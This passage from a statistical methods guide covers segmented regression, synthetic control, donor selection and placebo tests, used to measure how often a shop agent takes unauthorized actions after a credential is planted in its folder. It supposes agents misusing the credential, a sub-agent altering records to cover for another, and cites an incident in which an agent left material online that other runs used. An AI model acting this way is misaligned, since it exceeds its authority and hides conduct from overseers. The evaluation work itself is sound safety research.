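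Testing placebo dates can show that a trend often bends or jumps, but it cannot reveal a single break on the injection date, because every placebo test leaves that date out.

### Other baseline windows and trend forms

The researcher can also repeat the analysis with a shorter baseline. If drift leveled off halfway through, a line fitted only to the most recent blocks will project the plateau correctly. But a shorter baseline makes the estimate much less precise. For the shop agent, the standard error rises from 0.49 with all 40 baseline blocks to 0.84 with the last 20 and 1.70 with the last 10. Some disagreement between estimates from different windows is normal. The researcher should choose the main window before the injection to avoid picking the most convenient result.

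Changing the form of the trend has a similar drawback. A squared time term lets the baseline curve, but the uncertainty grows quickly as the analyst projects the curve forward. With this term, if the shop agent's baseline showed no curvature, the estimate would still be 1.475, but the standard error would be 1.17 and the 95% interval would run from −0.8 to 3.8. In Oregon, adding squared terms moved the estimate further from the randomized result because visits had been curving upward before the lottery.

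The following table compares four assumptions about the shop agent's drift:

| Assumption about later drift | Average effect |
|---|---|
| There was never any drift | 2.975 |
| Drift stops at the injection | 1.95 |
| Drift continues in a straight line | 1.475 |
| Drift continues in a straight line on the logit scale | 1.10 |

The baseline can rule out some of these assumptions. If blocks are independent, the slope of 0.05 is more than three times its standard error, so zero drift is unlikely. A curve that fits the baseline poorly is also easy to reject. But the last three assumptions fit it reasonably well, and choosing the one with the best fit would overstate our certainty about what came next.

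The length of the period after the injection can also change the result. Baicker and Svoronos fitted lines to Oregon's yearly visits before and after 2008. With data up to 2010, they found a highly significant jump and change in slope, but neither was significant once they added three more years of data. This is another reason to decide in advance when the run will end.

### Searching for breaks

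The change-point searches described earlier can also test whether the trend before the injection was stable. For each possible date b, the analyst calculates a statistic S(b) that measures how much better the data fit when the regression coefficients can change at that date. The search then keeps the largest value:

sup S = the largest S(b) over all dates b in the chosen range

Because the search tries so many dates, its threshold for significance has to be higher than for a single one.

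In Oregon, the search picked December 31, 2007, at the start of the sign-up period and two months before the insurance began. Baicker and Svoronos then tested for breaks at other dates and found 11 significant ones before the insurance began and six after. Some may have been false alarms from running so many tests, but an analyst without the randomized results could still have seen from the breaks that the trend was too unstable to project.

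The same search is less useful when the blocks are noisy. Suppose the shop agent's rate steps up by 1 point halfway through the baseline. A regression that also includes a trend estimates this step with a standard error of 0.63, because a step and a slope look similar. Even an analyst who knew when the step happened would detect it only about a third of the time, and a search over all dates would do worse. Yet a step of this size would make the temptation's average effect look 0.6 points smaller than it is.

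Finding no break in an agent's log of 60 noisy blocks shouldn't count for much, because the search could easily miss a moderate effect. Baicker and Svoronos suggest that finding no break anywhere is evidence that the intervention had no effect, but that seems too strong for a log like this. Tests that assume independent noise can also detect a false break when the series is a random walk or strongly autocorrelated.

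Analysts can also watch for breaks while the agent is running. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends calculating a score for each interaction and raising an alarm the first time a detection statistic passes a threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection of real changes. Xie notes that the score may depend on earlier interactions, and that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn or drift. An alarm before the injection would indicate that the trend had already changed. An alarm soon after the injection would show when behavior changed but would not identify the cause.

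If a search of the whole run finds the largest break in block 41, that is consistent with the credential having changed the agent's behavior. But any other event in the same block would produce the same result.

### How far the trend would have to bend

The researcher can avoid choosing a single form for the trend by asking how much it would have to change to overturn the conclusion. Suppose that after block 41, the shop agent's drift would have had a slope of 0.05 + d per block without the temptation. Over the 20 later blocks, this adds an average of 9.5d to the projection, so:

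average effect = 1.475 − 9.5d

If d is −0.05, drift stops and the effect is 1.95, as before. The effect would be zero only if d were about 0.155, meaning that drift became four times as fast just when the credential appeared.

This ignores the noise in the estimate. With independent blocks, the lower end of the 95% interval is 0.5 points, and a d of about 0.053 is enough to bring it down to zero. So if drift could have doubled in speed, we can no longer rule out that the credential had no effect. A doubling seems plausible, since the average pace of drift in the persona-drift conversations changed by about a factor of three after the second checkpoint.

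Choosing a reasonable limit for d is harder. One option is to compare the slopes in the first and second halves of the baseline. For the shop agent, the difference between these slopes has a standard error of 0.055, so even if the two estimates were identical, the true slope could have changed by about 0.11 in either direction. Allowing the trend to change that much after the injection gives average effects anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.5 points, before accounting for noise in the projection. If the researcher has earlier runs of the same agent without a temptation, those could provide a tighter limit.

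A limit on d restricts gradual changes but not sudden ones. If something else would have raised the agent's rate by J points in block 41 and kept it there, the formula becomes:

average effect = 1.475 − J − 9.5d

A jump J of 1.475 points from another cause would account for the entire estimate. Data from blocks 1 to 40 can't limit the size of J, so the researcher needs evidence from outside the agent's own baseline, such as a record of what else changed that day or donors that ran on the same day without the credential.

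## Choosing runs or sub-agents as donors

Donors can reveal that something other than the temptation caused a jump, if it affects them too. Suppose a payment company changes its website in block 41, and every agent that uses the site starts taking one more unauthorized action per hundred. The rates of donors that use the site would also rise by one point, so subtracting their rates from the shop agent's would remove the effect of the new website. But if the temptation affects the donors, subtracting their rates removes part of its effect too. A good donor therefore shares as many influences as possible with the treated run, except the temptation.

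### Four kinds of donor

| Donor | Influences it shares | Influences it doesn't share | Can the temptation affect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run, same model and task | Outside events, model updates, age of the run | Events inside the treated run | Only through something both runs use, such as an account or the open internet |
| Earlier run, same model and task | Age of the run | Outside events, any model update since then | No, if it ended before the injection |
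| Parallel run of another model | Outside events | Model updates, the model's own way of drifting and reacting | Only through something both runs use |
| Sub-agent in the treated run | Outside events, events inside the run, often the model | Its role, its notes, its recent work | Easily |

Parallel runs with the same model and task are the obvious first choice for donors. If agents get careless once their memory files fill up, a donor that started on the same day should get careless at about the same time. Akkil and colleagues' repeated runs had similar overall outcomes, which is encouraging, but runs that are only broadly similar may not match closely enough for an analyst to detect an effect of 1.5 points.

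If the treated run is a team, the donor runs should have the same members. In the same study, agents in the mixed-model town behaved differently from agents using the same model in a single-model town. Some of the difference could be chance, but if neighbors do influence an agent, a donor from a different team would misrepresent what the treated agent would have done without the temptation.

Earlier runs can't have reacted to the temptation, because it did not exist yet. Matched by age, they show how the shop agent's behavior usually changes between day 20 and day 30, which helps to set a limit on how much its rate of drift could have changed without the temptation. But they do little to rule out the effects of other events that coincided with the temptation, such as a change to a website.

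Runs of other models can share the treated run's schedule of events but may behave very differently. Akkil and colleagues gave their towns the same rules, starting conditions and schedule of weather and news. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reports 683 crimes in the Gemini town, 183 in the Grok town, two in the GPT-5-mini town and none in the Claude town. If the Gemini town had been the treated run, no weighted average of the other three could have come close to its crime count, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest value, here 183. The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns also died out within about a week, so they would have had no data for the later blocks.

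Even a good match can mislead if the donors are very different from the treated run. An equally weighted average of the Gemini and Claude towns would match a town with about 340 crimes, although neither resembles it. Abadie warns against averaging away large differences and recommends choosing donors that are similar to the treated unit. Models may also react differently to the same event. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) made the same small change to agents' personas in four model families. Interaction between the agents amplified its effect in three of them and dampened it in the fourth. A donor from another family could therefore match the shop agent for 40 blocks and then diverge from it after a minor event that both encountered.

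Sub-agents share the most with the treated agent. Suppose a team runs the shop, with one agent for purchasing, one for bookkeeping and two for customer service. The researcher leaves the credential in the purchasing agent's folder. If a supplier goes bankrupt, the whole team has to deal with it, whereas agents in a separate run may never have used that supplier. The drawback is that sub-agents have different roles, and the end of the month is busier for the bookkeeper than for anyone else.

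Abadie describes a trade-off in choosing donor regions for economic studies. Neighboring regions share the same economic shocks, which makes them good donors, but a policy in one region is also most likely to affect its neighbors. Sub-agents similarly share conditions with the agent being studied, but the temptation is more likely to affect them too. Separate runs are less likely to be affected by the temptation, but they soon diverge from the run being studied.

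### When the temptation affects a donor

Interference within a team can take several forms. The purchasing agent might mention the credential in the team's chat, and others might then use it or look for more. The bookkeeper might alter records to cover for the purchasing agent. If the purchasing agent uses up the team's allowance of model calls, the others may cut corners to finish their work. The shop's owner might also notice a strange payment and tighten the rules for everyone.

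The resulting bias depends on the donors' weights:

estimated effect = true effect − (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …)

Here w₁ is the weight of the first donor and s₁ is the change that the temptation causes in that donor's outcome. If the treated agent's outcome rises by 2 points and that of a donor with a weight of 0.5 rises by 1, the estimate is 2 − 0.5 × 1, or 1.5 points. If the donor instead becomes more careful and its outcome falls by 1 point, the estimate is 2.5. If every donor's outcome rises by 2 points, the estimate is zero, even though the temptation has spread through the whole team.

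A biased estimate can still be useful if the direction of the interference is known. Abadie discusses a study of how much German reunification hurt the West German economy, in which Austria made up 42% of the synthetic West Germany. If reunification also hurt Austria, for example by diverting investment to East Germany, the estimate is a lower bound on the damage to West Germany. The direction is harder to guess for agents. A sub-agent that learns about the credential might copy the misuse, report it, or become more cautious because it expects an investigation.

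*Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (2026) points out that a donor affected by the intervention may no longer be a credible comparison, however well it matched beforehand. In a team, the closest match before the injection could easily be the sub-agent that works most closely with the treated one, and so is most likely to hear about the credential.

*Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee, 2024) proposes a test for interference. Using only data from before the intervention, the analyst fits a regression that predicts each donor's next value from all the donors' current values. They then predict each donor's first value after the intervention and drop the donor if the actual value falls outside a chosen interval, such as one that should contain 80% of values.

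As O'Riordan and Gilligan-Lee acknowledge, the prediction also fails if something else changes at the same moment, which is a serious weakness for this purpose. If the payment company's new website raised every donor's rate in block 41, the test could drop them all, even though the researcher needs their rise to measure the website's effect. Noise also makes the test less reliable. If a donor is as noisy as the shop agent, a 1-point rise would fall outside the 80% interval only about 40% of the time, while an unaffected donor would fall outside it 20% of the time. Averaging over several blocks reduces the noise and can catch a delayed reaction, but it gives other events more time to affect the donors. Wrongly dropping a donor does little harm if the remaining donors still reflect all the influences on the treated run.

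Separate runs can also interfere with each other if they can access the same external systems. In July 2026, an agent in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) left public messages and reusable material online that agents in other runs found and used, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Runs therefore need separate accounts and storage, and even that may not be enough if they have open internet access.

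### How soon identical runs diverge

Two runs with the same model, instructions and task begin to differ almost at once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had three models attempt 500 software repairs ten times under each of several settings, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Two attempts typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. For one agent, the median point of divergence was the fifth token. Setting the temperature to 0, which is supposed to make a model always choose its most likely next token, only delayed the median to token 56.

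A small difference between two attempts can lead to very different outcomes. In one pair, the agent's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. It then wrote in one attempt that it would search for a piece of code, and in the other that it would check the source code. In the first attempt, it looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and succeeded.

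Interaction between agents can widen such gaps. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five agents debate policy questions for 20 rounds. They measured the average distance between repeated runs' preferences and fitted a growth rate, λ, to its logarithm. For one question at temperature 0, λ was 0.022 per round when all five agents used the same model without assigned roles, and 0.095 when the models were mixed. At these rates, the distance would grow by 46% between rounds 3 and 20 for the first committee and fivefold for the second.

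Rewording the question without changing its meaning also made runs diverge and often changed the final decision. This happened even when Shimao and colleagues made the software fully deterministic, so that exact repeats were identical. On all four questions they tested, runs diverged more slowly when agents saw only the last three arguments instead of the last 15. An agent that rereads weeks of its own notes may therefore diverge more than one that regularly starts afresh.

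By block 41, two copies of the shop agent have made 20 days of separate decisions. One may have switched suppliers in block 9 while the other kept the old supplier. If the old supplier raises its prices that day, only the second agent has a new problem, and perhaps a new reason to overstep, even if the two agents' rates of unauthorized actions had matched closely until then. *Policy Analysis using Synthetic Controls in Continuous-Time* (2021) makes the general point that the relation between a treated unit and its donors can change over time, so that weights from the past no longer fit.

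Agents can take different paths and still have similar average results. Bjarnason and colleagues' agents took different routes almost from the start, but the share of repairs they completed varied by only 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across ten repeats. However, unlike the tasks in a 30-day run, each repair started from a clean state, so a bad decision in one could not affect the next.

The researcher can directly measure how much agents diverge on their own by running several with no temptation. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) took this approach, following eight parallel worlds per condition to see how differences between them developed as agents' choices accumulated. Early differences depended on only a few choices, so they were less reliable. Similarly, a few days of baseline may not show whether two shop agents will stay comparable.

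A simple formula shows how much similarity is needed for donors to reduce the noise. Suppose each run's blocks scatter around their trend with a variance of 1, and any two runs' deviations in the same block have a correlation of r. If the analyst subtracts the average of k equally weighted donors, the variance of the gap is:

(1 + 1/k)(1 − r)

The gap is less noisy than the treated run alone only if r is above 0.5 with one donor, or above 0.2 with four. For the shop agent, r can't exceed 0.27, because the other 0.73 of the variance comes from sampling actions independently in each run. A single donor would therefore add noise, and even four perfectly synchronized donors would reduce the variance only to 0.91 of the treated run's. Donors are useful here mainly because they can reveal shared drift and outside events that a projected line would miss.

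Identical instructions also don't guarantee that the model will play the same kind of agent in every run. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, make this argument about language models that play people in simulated experiments. A model told to play a 30-year-old man may play a serious athlete when a health coach uses technical terms, and someone less active when another coach speaks more generally. If the second man is more satisfied, the second coach may be better, or the model may be playing someone who is easier to please. Lin and colleagues conclude that such experiments resemble observational studies, in which groups may differ for reasons other than the treatment.

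The argument applies only partly to a planted temptation. If finding the credential makes the model act like a dishonest employee, that change is part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. A change with another cause, such as a week of angry customers in only one run, is a problem. Lin and colleagues suggest checking for hidden differences with negative control outcomes, which depend on the same hidden traits but should not respond to the intervention. They use stable traits such as race for simulated people, and a researcher studying the shop agent might use the number of arithmetic mistakes in its stock counts. If the treated run and its donors start to differ on this measure too, they have probably diverged for reasons unrelated to the credential. Finding no difference is less informative, because mistakes in stock counts may have little to do with whatever makes an agent overstep.

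### Lining up the clocks

The analyst must also decide which block of a donor to compare with block 41 of the treated run. Matching by calendar time ensures both blocks contain the same outside events, but the agents may be doing different work. In the earlier example, 1% of bookkeeping actions and 5% of purchasing actions were outside the agent's authority. If the treated agent spends four blocks on purchasing while its donor does bookkeeping, the gap in those blocks is 4 percentage points even if the temptation has no effect. This adds a false effect of 0.8 points to the average over 20 blocks.

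Matching by task stage solves this problem but creates others. If the donor reached the purchasing stage three days earlier, its blocks come from before the payment company changed its website, so they can't show what the change did. Clock time can matter even to agents at the same stage. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks with access tokens that expire, limits on requests per period and scheduled downtime. An agent that reaches the same step an hour later may find that its token has expired.

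The temptation can also affect how soon the treated agent reaches each stage. If the credential distracts it for two days, matching by stage would pair its blocks after the delay with earlier blocks from the donor, which would hide the delay. Stages also rarely have clear boundaries, so an analyst could move the boundaries until the result looked right.

Matching runs by turn number is no better. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) compared eight runs of an agent turn by turn and scored how much their actions disagreed, with 0 meaning the actions were always equivalent. A small model from 2024 scored 0.672 on one set of tasks and 0.873 on a set of airline customer service tasks. Some of this disagreement may reflect timing, because runs that take the same actions in a different order also count as disagreeing. Current models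 may be more consistent, but two runs at the same turn could still be in different situations.

For the main analysis, calendar time is usually safer, combined with the adjustment for task mix described earlier. Stages are safest in a second analysis, with boundaries the agent can't influence, such as the end of the month or a new assignment from the owner. If some donors work faster, the analyst can stretch or compress their timelines, but should estimate the adjustment only from blocks before the injection, because fitting it to later blocks could remove part of the effect. Lining up irregular series also means either discarding data or filling gaps with estimates.

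### Excluding donors before seeing the outcomes

Choosing donors only by how well they match makes it possible to cherry-pick them, as *Dynamical systems theory for causal inference with application to synthetic control methods* (2018) warns. With ten possible donors, there are 1,023 ways to choose at least one, and several of those combinations may fit the baseline about equally well but give different effects. The researcher can prevent this by writing down exclusion rules before the injection. For the shop agent, these could be:

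1. Exclude any sub-agent that can read the credential's folder or the treated agent's messages and notes. Exclude any run that shares an account, a budget or storage with the treated run. Access is enough, because a log may not show every contact.
2. Exclude any donor that comes across a similar temptation by chance, such as a customer's card number in an email.
3. Exclude any donor that has a large shock of its own that would not have reached the treated run, such as a suspended account. For the study of California's tobacco program, Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller dropped states that had started large tobacco programs or sharply raised cigarette taxes.
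4. Exclude any run with a different model version, system prompt, set of tools or team.
5. Exclude any run that ends early or has long gaps in its log.

Some of these exclusions depend on what happens after the injection, so the researcher can't list them all in advance. But the judge scores the actions only after the run ends, so the researcher can apply the exclusion rules to the logs before any scores exist, then calculate the weights from blocks 1 to 40 and record them before looking at the later scores. Abadie considers this one of the method's advantages, because the weights don't depend on outcomes after the intervention.

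Strict exclusion rules may leave only donors that match the treated run poorly. The analyst can show how much the exclusions worsen the match by comparing it in blocks 1 to 40 with and without the excluded donors. If no weighted average of the remaining donors comes close to the treated run, Abadie advises against using a standard synthetic control.

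## Weighting the donors and testing the gap

Suppose nine parallel runs pass the exclusion rules. The analyst has to choose their weights and then measure how often runs without a temptation drift as far from their own synthetic controls as the shop agent does.

### Choosing the weights

Call the shop agent run 1 and the donors runs 2 to 10. Yⱼₜ is the outcome of run j in block t, and wⱼ is the weight of donor j. The analyst looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible over the 40 blocks before the injection:

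sum over t = 1 to 40 of (Y₁ₜ − w₂Y₂ₜ − w₃Y₃ₜ − … − w₁₀Y₁₀ₜ)²

No weight may be negative, and the weights must add up to one. With these limits, many donors usually get a weight of exactly zero, so it is easy to see which runs the comparison depends on. The same weights then give the effect in each later block:

effect in block t = Y₁ₜ − (w₂Y₂ₜ + w₃Y₃ₜ + … + w₁₀Y₁₀ₜ)

In the example, only two donors receive any weight:

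| | Weight | Average, blocks 1–40 | Average, blocks 41–60 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.6 | 3.225% | 5.5% | +2.275 |
| Run B | 0.4 | 2.725% | 5.0% | +2.275 |
| Synthetic control | | 3.025% | 5.3% | +2.275 |
| Shop agent | | 3.025% | 6.0% | +2.975 |

The estimated effect is 6.0 − 5.3, or 0.7 percentage points. It corresponds to 56 of the 480 unauthorized actions in the later sample and is less than half the 1.475 points from the segmented regression. Under the regression's assumptions, the agent's rate would have risen by 1.5 points anyway, but the donors' rates rose by 2.275 points without any credential.

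The synthetic control has to match the shop agent's whole path before the injection, not just its average. The agent's rate rose by 0.05 points per block during the baseline. A mixture of donors that stayed flat at 3.025% for the whole run would have the same baseline average, but the estimated effect would be 2.975 points, the same as the plain before-and-after difference. A mixture with the same baseline average that fell by 0.05 points per block throughout the run would give an estimate of 4.475 points.

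The usual measure of fit is the root mean squared prediction error (RMSPE), which is the square root of the average squared gap across blocks. It doesn't separate good fits from bad ones well when the blocks are noisy. If every run has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the gap has a variance of 1 + 0.6² + 0.4², or 1.52, so even a perfect synthetic control would have an RMSPE of about 1.23. With the same noise, the flat mixture, which misses the drift completely, would have an RMSPE of only about 1.36.

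Averaging the gap over ten blocks at a time makes the problem much easier to see. For the flat mixture, the four averages would be around −0.75, −0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 points, each with noise of about 0.4 points. For a good match, all four would be near zero.

The analyst can also choose the weights using only blocks 1 to 20 and see whether the synthetic control still follows the agent in blocks 21 to 40. Ignoring any error in the weights, the average gap in this test has a standard error of 0.28 points. The placebo-date test for the projected line had a standard error of 0.84 points, because the analyst had to extend an estimated slope. The synthetic control test is therefore more likely to reveal a bad comparison.

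### Why a long match is better evidence than a short one

The usual justification for synthetic control is a factor model, which describes what every run's outcome would be without the temptation. Pickett, Hill and Cowan (2026), in *Synthetic Control Misconceptions*, give a general version. Without the terms for observed characteristics, and with a single hidden influence, it is:

Yⱼₜ = δₜ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ

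- δₜ is anything that affects all runs equally in block t.
- λₜ is a hidden influence that changes over time, such as how demanding the shops' customers are.
- μⱼ is how strongly run j responds to that influence.
- εⱼₜ is noise in that run and block.

Because the weights add up to one, δₜ cancels out when the analyst subtracts the synthetic control. Without a temptation, the gap would be:

gap in block t = λₜ × (μ₁ − weighted average of the donors' μⱼ) + noise

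The comparison is fair if the expression in parentheses is zero, meaning that the mixture responds to demanding customers as strongly as the shop agent does. Nobody can observe μⱼ, but over 20 days customers probably go through several demanding and several easy spells. A mixture that responds too weakly would fall short of the agent's rate in every demanding spell. If its rate stays close to the agent's in all of them, it probably has about the right sensitivity. This reasoning only covers influences that varied during the baseline.

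A match over a short baseline can easily be luck. Suppose the baseline is a single block, and ten runs have unrelated outcomes drawn from the same distribution. Any given run has a 20% chance of being the highest or lowest of the ten. In the other 80% of cases, some weighted average of the other nine matches it perfectly.

*The Augmented Synthetic Control Method* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein, 2018) derives a limit on the error under a factor model. Part of that limit comes from donors that receive a large weight only because their noise happened to resemble the treated unit's. This part grows slowly with the number of donors and shrinks with the square root of the number of baseline periods, so a baseline four times as long halves it. Cutting the same 20 days into shorter blocks doesn't help, because it adds no new actions.

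Small mismatches can also grow after the injection. Spruk (2026), in *Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks*, shows that:

size of the bias ≤ leverage × systematic misfit

The systematic misfit is the part of the RMSPE that does not come from noise. Leverage measures how far the later conditions are from the baseline conditions. If the shop agent and its synthetic control differ only in level and steady drift, the leverage for the average of blocks 41 to 60 is √(1 + 30²/133.25), or about 2.8, where 30 is the distance between the middles of the two periods and 133.25 is the average squared distance of the baseline blocks from their own middle. A systematic misfit of 0.2 points could therefore bias the average effect by up to 0.56 points, which is most of the 0.7-point estimate, but it would raise the RMSPE only from 1.23 to 1.25.

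### Comparing the gap with placebo gaps

If the match is right, the average gap has a standard error of only 0.28 points and a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 1.2. This is narrower than the interval from the segmented regression, but it leaves out the possibility that two similar runs drift apart for reasons of their own. A placebo test across donors measures how often that happens:

1. Pretend that one of the donors received the credential in block 41, and build a synthetic control for it from the other nine runs.
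2. Divide its RMSPE after block 40 by its RMSPE before. The division is necessary because a donor that never had a good match will usually have a large gap afterward too.
3. Repeat this for every donor, and calculate the same ratio for the shop agent.
4. Rank all ten ratios from largest to smallest. The p-value is the shop agent's rank divided by ten.

In the study of California's tobacco program, California had the largest ratio of 39 states, so p was 1/39, or 0.026. For the shop agent, a constant gap of 0.7 points would give an RMSPE of about 1.42 after the injection and a ratio of 1.15. If one of the nine donors had a larger ratio, the shop agent would rank second of ten and p would be 0.2, so the gap could easily have arisen without the credential.

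The RMSPE ratio is a poor choice for an effect this small because it squares the gap in every block, and most of each square is noise. The average gap is more sensitive because noise in different blocks partly cancels out. If the true effect is a constant 0.7 points and all runs are equally noisy, the shop agent would rank first of ten in about a quarter of experiments with the ratio, but in well over half with the size of the average gap. Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, note that the placebo test works with any summary statistic. The analyst should choose the statistic before the injection, since trying both would give two chances of a good rank.

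#### The smallest possible p-value

With J donors, the treated unit can at best rank first of J + 1, so p can't be lower than 1/(J + 1). That minimum is 0.1 with nine donors and 0.05 with 19. *The inclusive Synthetic Control Method* (2024) reports an application with 15 clean donors, where the smallest possible p was 1/16, or about 0.06, so the test could not have been significant at the 5% level however large the effect. Researchers often drop donors whose own synthetic controls fit poorly, which raises the minimum further.

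Lei and Sudijono propose a test that leaves out two units at a time instead of one. The number of comparisons then grows with the square of the number of units, which allows much finer p-values. On the California data, the test gave a p-value of 0.024, close to the ordinary test's 0.026. In simulations with 30 states and a threshold of 2%, which the ordinary test can't reach, false positives stayed below the threshold. But the proven guarantee is weaker. With ten runs and a threshold of 5%, it only limits false positives to 10%, so the test can't replace additional runs.

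#### What the rank assumes

The rank is a valid p-value if each of the ten runs was equally likely to receive the temptation. If the researcher picked the shop agent because it was already behaving oddly, a large gap is less surprising. Lei and Sudijono calculated that the California result could lose its significance at the 5% level if the states' chances of adopting the program differed from equal chances by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. Differences of that size seem likely for policies that states choose for themselves.

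The treated run can also distort the placebos. In step 1, each donor's synthetic control can draw on nine runs, including the shop agent's. If the credential changed the shop agent's behavior, any donor that relies on that run will show a false gap. *Synthetic Control* gives an example where this may have happened. Texas rapidly expanded its prisons from 1993, and its ratio for the number of Black men in prison was the second largest of 46 states, after Illinois. Illinois made up 36% of the synthetic Texas, so Texas may well have had a large weight in the synthetic Illinois. The Texas prisons could then have caused part of the gap in Illinois. Leaving the treated run out of the placebo comparisons avoids this problem, but the placebos then have one fewer possible donor than the treated run, and the rank is no longer an exact p-value.

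### When no mixture of donors matches

If the shop agent oversteps more often than all nine donors in most blocks, no set of weights can match it, just as no mixture of the other towns could match the Gemini town's crime count. In *Incentive-Aware Synthetic Control*, Ngo, Harris and colleagues (2023) use the term "overlap" for the requirement that some combination of donors can reproduce the treated unit, and they propose two tests for it. They show that overlap can fail when units choose their own treatment. For example, viewers who expect to watch a lot are more likely to buy a yearly subscription, so viewers who pay as they go may be a poor comparison for them. The same problem would arise if a researcher put the credential in every run and counted a run as treated only if the agent found it. The agents that search the most folders would all be in the treated group, so none of the donors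 would be similar to them.

If no mixture of donors matches the treated series before the injection, the safest choice is to avoid synthetic control. The alternatives replace the missing match with an assumption. Suppose the closest mixture averages 2.425% before the injection, which is 0.6 points too low, and 4.7% after it.

| Method | Counterfactual, blocks 41–60 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
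| Ordinary synthetic control | 4.7% | 1.3 |
| Demeaned synthetic control | 5.3% | 0.7 |
| Augmented synthetic control, coefficient of 1.5 | 5.6% | 0.4 |

Demeaned synthetic control subtracts each run's own baseline average before choosing the weights, so the donors only have to move in parallel with the treated run. It assumes that the 0.6-point difference would have stayed constant. In *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit*, Ferman and Pinto (2019) found that demeaned synthetic control can substantially reduce bias and variance compared with difference-in-differences, which compares the treated unit's change with the plain average change of all donors. But they show that when the match is imperfect and the choice of treated unit depends on hidden influences, synthetic control is generally biased, however long the baseline.

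A constant difference might not be realistic for agents. If the shop agent is 25% more likely than the donors to overstep in any situation, its rate would have reached about 5.9% without the credential, and the true effect is only about 0.1 points. Demeaning corrects for a difference in level but not for a difference in how strongly runs respond. Spruk shows that when the treated unit's sensitivity is outside the donors' range, this limitation applies to every method that uses only non-negative weights adding up to one, including demeaned versions.

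Augmented synthetic control estimates from the donors how much an early difference matters later. Ben-Michael and colleagues fit a model, m, that predicts each donor's later outcome from its baseline, then use it to correct the synthetic control:

counterfactual = weighted average of donors + (m for the treated run − weighted average of m for the donors)

In a simplified version, m uses only the baseline average. If donors with a baseline average 1 point higher tend to have a later rate 1.5 points higher, the correction is 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.9 points, which gives the last row of the table. With a perfect match, the correction is zero and the method is the same as ordinary synthetic control.

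Ben-Michael and colleagues recommend ridge regression for m, which pulls the coefficients toward zero to avoid fitting noise. The correction allows some negative weights, so a rise in a negatively weighted donor lowers the counterfactual. This lets the analyst extrapolate beyond the donors' range, but the result then depends on the model being right outside that range. With only nine donors, the shop agent's coefficient would be very uncertain, and the estimated effect would change by 0.06 points for every 0.1 change in the coefficient.

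Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on the economies of the 50 US states over 89 quarters. When the data followed a factor model, the method had over 75% less bias than synthetic control used regardless of fit. The improvement was smaller with four times as much noise. Their theory also shows that the correction can increase the error in very noisy data if the ridge penalty is too weak. *Small Samples and Short Panels* (2026) notes that the bound on the method's error shrinks as the baseline gets longer. Augmentation is therefore most promising for agents with many sampled actions per block, a long baseline and a moderate mismatch.

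A mismatch that is large relative to the estimated effect is a warning sign. When Ben-Michael and colleagues studied Kansas's 2012 tax cuts, output per person in the ordinary synthetic Kansas was 2% to 4% too high in 2004 and 2005. The estimated effect was a 3% fall, so the error before the cuts was as large as the effect. The augmented versions matched better and still gave a negative effect, and placebo dates in 2009, 2010 and 2011 gave effects near zero.

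### Giving recent blocks more weight

An agent's first days may be a poor guide to its later behavior, because it is still filling its notes and learning what its owner wants. Synthetic difference-in-differences, which Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Synthetic Difference in Differences*, gives weights to time periods as well as donors. It makes three changes to the ordinary method:

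- The donors only have to move in parallel with the treated run, as in the demeaned version.
- A ridge penalty spreads the weight over more donors, so the estimate depends less on any one of them.
- Each baseline period also gets a weight. The periods with the most weight are those that best predict the donors' own later outcomes, up to a constant.

Suppose the shop agent's lead over its donors grew steadily from 0 to 0.4 points during the baseline. A demeaned synthetic control would subtract the average lead, 0.2 points, from the later gap. Synthetic difference-in-differences would subtract almost 0.4 points if its time weights fell mostly on the last few baseline blocks. Neither method would account for the lead continuing to grow.

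These choices can change the result a lot. For California's tobacco program, Arkhangelsky and colleagues estimated that yearly sales per person fell by an average of 27.4 packs with difference-in-differences (standard error 16.4), 19.8 with synthetic control (7.7) and 13.4 with their own method (7.6). They consider their own estimate more credible when it differs from synthetic control. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey, says it may seem surprising that ordinary synthetic control leaves out constant differences between units, since most other methods for panel data include them.

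The method is less suited to nine runs. The shop agent has 40 baseline blocks but only nine donors, so many different sets of time weights could predict the donors' later outcomes equally well. The theory behind the confidence intervals also requires many donors, many baseline periods, and not too much autocorrelation within each run. A team that runs dozens of copies of an agent could meet these conditions more easily.

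### Combining donors with the agent's own past

Some researchers have only two or three donors, none of them very similar to the treated run. In that case, it may be better to use the donors and the run's own history together. Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues (2015), in *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models*, describe a way to do this, which Google released as the software package CausalImpact. A simple version is:

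outcome in block t = Lₜ + β₂Y₂ₜ + β₃Y₃ₜ + … + noise

Lₜ is a local trend that the donors don't explain. Unlike the straight line in a segmented regression, it can change direction:

Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ + sₜ + noise

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + noise

Here sₜ is the current slope. The analyst can add a daily or weekly cycle. The coefficients β don't have to be positive or add up to one. To avoid fitting noise, the model gives each β a substantial prior probability of being exactly zero and averages its predictions over many possible sets of donors. The analyst fits the model to the baseline, then uses the donors' later outcomes to predict the later blocks.

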